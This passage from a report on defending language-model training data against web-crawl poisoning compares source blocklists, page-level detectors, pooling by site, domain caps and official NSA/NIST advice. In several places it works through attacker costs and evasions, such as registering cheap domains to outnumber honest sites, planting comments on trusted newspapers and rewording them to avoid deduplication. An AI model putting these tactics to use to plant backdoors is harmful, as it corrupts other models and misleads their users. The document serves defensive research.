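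For human-written examples, they took 10,000 sites that Common Crawl had copied in October 2014, before modern language models existed. For machine-written ones, they replaced the main text on the pages of 1,172 sites with text from eight language models. They scored several pages from each site and summarized the scores by nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. A simple classifier then classified the whole site from these nine numbers.

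| Pages scored per site | Human-written sites wrongly flagged | Machine-written sites missed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.70% | 15.2% |
| 15 | 0.12% | 1.5% |

Nine out of ten trials did at least this well, so these figures somewhat understate the classifier's typical performance. Most of the improvement came with the first five pages. The classifier also missed only 2% to 3% of machine-written sites from two commercial website builders whose sites it had not trained on.

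The remaining errors show that mistakes on pages from the same site aren't independent. The classifier flagged one human-written site that hosts the Bible, which appears so often in language models' training data that the detector mistakes its wording for machine-written text. It also flagged an HP shopping site where the extraction software had left the same disclaimers on many pages. Scoring more pages from sites like these only makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. A poison detector would have the same problem with a security blog that quotes poisoned text.

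The method could not classify most of the sites from recent Common Crawl snapshots because fewer than a third had the 15 usable pages it requires. It also looks for sites where nearly all the text is machine-written, so the results don't apply to a forum with a few planted posts.

He and Govindan found that many of the machine-written sites share an owner. This suggests that developers could counter an attacker who spreads poison over many domains by linking those domains to each other. If a developer could link the attacker's 25 domains in the earlier example, their 1,500 pages would produce about 88 flags, compared with the normal 15. Possible links include a shared IP address, similar registration details or the same unusual page template. A shared IP address alone is weak evidence because unrelated sites can have the same one.

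### Learning theory for data grouped by source

Computer scientists have proved limits on how well any algorithm can learn from partly corrupted data. The limits are less severe if the algorithm knows which examples came from the same source.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered a single pooled dataset. An algorithm has to learn a rule that sorts examples into two classes, while an adversary controls a share ε of the examples. To guarantee an error rate below e, the share has to satisfy

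ε < e / (1 + e)

An algorithm can reach an error rate of 10% only if the adversary controls less than about 9.1% of the examples. The proof uses two rules that give different answers on some examples. An adversary that controls more than the limit can choose its examples so that the data look exactly the same whichever rule is true. The algorithm then has to guess, even with more data or computing power.

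Grouping changes this because a source that differs too much from the others gives itself away. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, considered the problem of learning how often people type each word when many phones each supply a little data and some of their owners are malicious. If ε is now the malicious share of the sources, and each source supplies k examples, the unavoidable error is of the order of

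ε / √k

An invented example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose half of all printer recommendations on honest sites favor HP, and each site has 100 recommendations. By chance, the HP share on an honest site will typically be about five percentage points above or below 50%. A site at 60% wouldn't stand out, but one at 100% would. If 1% of sites are malicious and each stays at 60%, they move the overall average by 0.1 points. If the data were pooled and nobody could tell the sites apart, they could all go to 100% and move the average by 0.5 points. With 10,000 recommendations per site, chance variation falls to half a point, so malicious sites would have to stay near 51% and would move the average by only 0.01 points.

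*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from estimating frequencies to learning rules. It proved that an algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible rule if fewer than half the sources are malicious and each source supplies enough examples. The paper's algorithm compares every pair of sources by finding the rule whose error rate differs most between the two. It keeps a source if this difference is small for at least half of the other sources, then trains on the sources it kept. It doesn't need to know in advance which sources are honest, or how many.

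With G honest sources, the excess error shrinks roughly in line with

1/√(G·k) + ε/√k

if constants and logarithms are left out. The first term is the ordinary error from having limited honest data. The second is the cost of the adversary, and adding more sources doesn't reduce it if the malicious share stays the same. Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that merging all the sources first and then applying any learning algorithm to the pool can't give this protection. Most training pipelines do merge their sources in this way, even if they have already removed some by address.

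### Where the web departs from the theory

These theorems assume that honest sources resemble each other. Konstantinov and colleagues assume all honest examples come from the same distribution. Qiao and Valiant allow honest sources to differ from a common distribution by up to η, but the guaranteed error then grows by an amount proportional to η. Websites can differ greatly, as a gardening site and a medical journal do, so an algorithm that kept only the sites resembling half the others would discard the gardening site, along with most small languages and rare subjects.

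A developer could instead compare sites within one subject and language, where honest sites are more alike. But the narrower the group, the easier it is for an attacker to outnumber its honest members. An attacker would have to add 33.6 million domains to make up half the crawl, which would cost $336 million at $10 each. If only 20 sites discuss an obscure printer, an attacker could outnumber them with 21 domains for $210.

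Qiao and Valiant's guarantee also requires that fewer than one source in 900 be malicious. If all mostly machine-written sites counted as malicious, the web would be far over that limit. Such sites made up 20.9% of those He and Govindan classified from Common Crawl's snapshots of January to July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. Konstantinov and colleagues' limit is higher, at one half, but it depends on honest sites being alike.

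The theory also assumes that honest sources are entirely clean, so a newspaper with one poisoned comment counts as a corrupted source. An attacker who posted one comment on each of many reputable sites could therefore exceed the permitted share of corrupted sources while changing very little text.

The amount of computation is a further obstacle. Comparing every pair among 33.6 million domains would take about 560 trillion comparisons, each involving a search over possible rules. The running time of Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, such as words. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) presents faster methods for simpler cases, but none of this work concerns language models.

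For backdoors, the most important difference is that the theory averages error over ordinary examples, so mistakes on inputs that almost never occur barely count. By Kearns and Li's formula, the poisoned share in Souly's largest training run makes an error rate of only about 0.00016% unavoidable, yet the backdoor worked. The theorems are therefore more relevant to harm that grows with the share of bad text. The theory still supports keeping each page's source attached to it, because merging the data destroys useful evidence.

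### Using a source's record to interpret a document's score

A developer can combine the methods by using the source's record as a starting estimate and adjusting it for each page's text. If r is the detection rate and f the false positive rate, a flag changes the odds that a page is poisoned as follows:

odds after a flag = odds before × r/f

A flag from the weak detector multiplies the odds by 30, and the lack of a flag multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f), or about 0.7. The first starting estimate in the table corresponds to 250 poisoned documents in a billion, and the others are invented.

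| Source | Chance that a page is poisoned, before the text is scored | After a flag | Without a flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average site | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 5.7 million |
| New domain with no record | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Site where a sample was 10% poisoned | 1 in 10 | 77% | 7% |

If the developer drops every page with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being poisoned, that removes everything from the last site, only the flagged pages from the new domain, and nothing from the average site. Source exclusion is then the extreme case, where the source's record is bad enough to put every page over the threshold, whatever its text contains.

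A site's good record could also protect an attacker. If the developer starts by estimating a 1 in 100 million chance that any document from a trusted newspaper's site is poisoned, the estimate will stay low even after a detector flags a planted comment. The newspaper's record is evidence about its own articles, so the developer should give the comments a separate starting estimate. The developer should also avoid counting the same evidence twice, for example by combining a detector's new flag with a bad site record based on that detector's earlier flags.

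There is some evidence that combining the two kinds of information improves accuracy. Kondrup and colleagues classified domains more accurately with links and text together than with either alone. But they judged whole domains, mostly for phishing, so the size of the gain may differ for poisoned pages.

### Limits on new and unknown sources

A cap on the number of pages from each domain works even if the detector misses every poisoned document. With a cap of ten pages, an attacker who needs 250 documents has to get 25 domains into the dataset. With a cap of one, the attacker needs 250 domains, which cost $2,500 at $10 each. But a cap of ten would also remove 50 of the gardening site's 60 pages, and a cap of one would remove 59.

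Pooling can limit an attacker in a similar way while removing far fewer pages from honest sites. In the earlier example, it kept the attacker to roughly ten poisoned pages per small site and left clean sites intact. A developer could therefore rely on pooling where the detector has some power, and use a strict cap only for domains with no record. The cap should count a domain's pages across all snapshots in the dataset, because the attacker could otherwise contribute ten new pages every month.

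Holding back new domains for a year also helps the document detector. During that year, a site may accumulate enough pages for the detector to pool, and researchers may discover the attack. The developer can then apply the newest detector to the oldest held pages before admitting any of them. Some sites, such as a plumber's website with five pages, will never reach He and Govindan's minimum of 15 usable pages. A person could check a few of these sites, or the developer could admit them under the cap.

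On a blogging platform, a cap, like a waiting period, has to apply to each blog separately. Otherwise one attacker's blog could use up the cap for the whole platform. The developer may also need to limit the number of new blogs admitted from one platform.

### Comments and changes between snapshots

Graf and colleagues haven't tested their proposal to filter visitors' comments separately from the main text. Separate filtering should help catch random characters, which stand out more when a detector scores a comment on its own, but a fluent recommendation would still look normal.

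A filter might detect the fluent comments by their repetition. In each of their training experiments, Graf and colleagues drew the poison from only 40 short exchanges, so a campaign of 10,000 comments would repeat each exchange about 250 times. Deduplicating whole pages misses these copies because the articles around them differ. Deduplicating comments separately would catch them unless the attacker used a language model to reword each one, which can be done cheaply.

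Grouping comments by author is usually more useful than grouping them by website, because one person can post the same claim under articles on 250 newspapers' sites. A developer could group comments by displayed name, links or similar wording, and then count the detector's flags for each group. Similar wording is probably a better guide than names, which are easy to change.

Their other suggestion, comparing successive snapshots, would suit an old article that suddenly gets a comment recommending a printer. But ordinary pages also change, and many have no earlier copy in Common Crawl. The developer could instead wait for a later copy and drop comments that moderators have removed, but this wouldn't catch anything on sites where nobody moderates.

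### Official advice

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance published that May by security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Its first recommendation is to use data from authoritative sources where possible and to record where every item came from. For data crawled from the web, however, it calls judgments about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". A company that can choose a few reliable databases can follow both pieces of advice, but a developer who needs trillions of tokens still has no usable list of trusted domains.

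The guidance instead recommends consensus. For instance, a developer could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, because an attacker would then have to poison many of them. This is close to the approach of Konstantinov and colleagues, and has the same weaknesses. It would discard the only article about a rare apple variety, and it could accept a false story that the Pravda network had published on 150 sites. For consensus to be useful, the developer has to count independent owners rather than websites, which requires information about the sources.

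The agencies recommend the defenses that Carlini and colleagues proposed for the attacks they described: hashes for lists of web addresses, and randomized or delayed snapshots for sites such as Wikipedia. They add that publishers of such lists should regularly download the content again to check it. The agencies also recommend anomaly detection, and advise organizations not to use crawled data for now if they can't check it properly.

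The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. This now looks doubtful as a defense against backdoors, given the later experiments by Souly and colleagues and in *Homeopathic Learning*. Adding data may still dilute attacks that depend on the proportion of poisoned data, but a developer shouldn't rely on it.

In its classification of attacks on AI, the US standards institute NIST (2025) recommends checking hashes to guard against hijacked domains and filtering out poisoned text, but warns that finding poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". Filters work better when the attacker controls a large part of the data and worse against small, stealthy attacks. NIST also cites a proof that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data.

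Some of the defenses NIST describes come with mathematical guarantees. One kind divides the training data into subsets, trains a model on each, and combines the models' outputs by majority vote. Knowing each page's source would strengthen this guarantee. Suppose an attacker has 259 poisoned pages on seven domains, and the developer trains 100 models. If the developer assigns pages to subsets at random, the poison will reach about 93 of the models. If the developer keeps each domain within one subset, the poison can reach at most seven, too few to control a majority vote. But each model would train on only about 1% of the data, which is a severe handicap for a large language model. Researchers also designed most of these defenses for image classifiers.

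NIST also describes poison forensics, which traces an attack found in a finished model back to the training examples that caused it. If the developer has kept the examples' web addresses and crawl dates, they can use the result to add a dated entry to the blocklist for the next training run. Draganov and colleagues similarly recommend combining records of where the data came from with checks on whole datasets and on the finished model.

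### No direct comparison

In its guidance, the NSA asks developers to provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results. Little such evidence exists for source exclusion. None of the experiments by Souly, Graf, O'Brien, He and their colleagues tested a source list, a document detector and a combination of the two on the same poisoned crawl. The comparison between the methods therefore relies on results from different datasets, attacks and detectors, and most of the gains from combining the methods are calculated rather than measured, as in the pooling example.

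Researchers could run much of this experiment safely. They could plant poison in stored copies of pages, as Graf and colleagues did, and train small models on the filtered data. Souly's smallest datasets had only 6 billion tokens. They should report the attack's success and how much good text each filter removed, by language and subject.

The source list would be the hardest part to test fairly. No real blocklist contains a hostile domain invented for the experiment, so researchers would have to assume how soon someone would list it. They could base that assumption on how long phishing domains take to be listed, but phishing has victims who report it. They could also register real domains, publish harmless marked text on them, and see which pages reached public datasets. That would measure how easily a new domain gets past existing filters, but not how quickly anyone would notice poisoned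 text.
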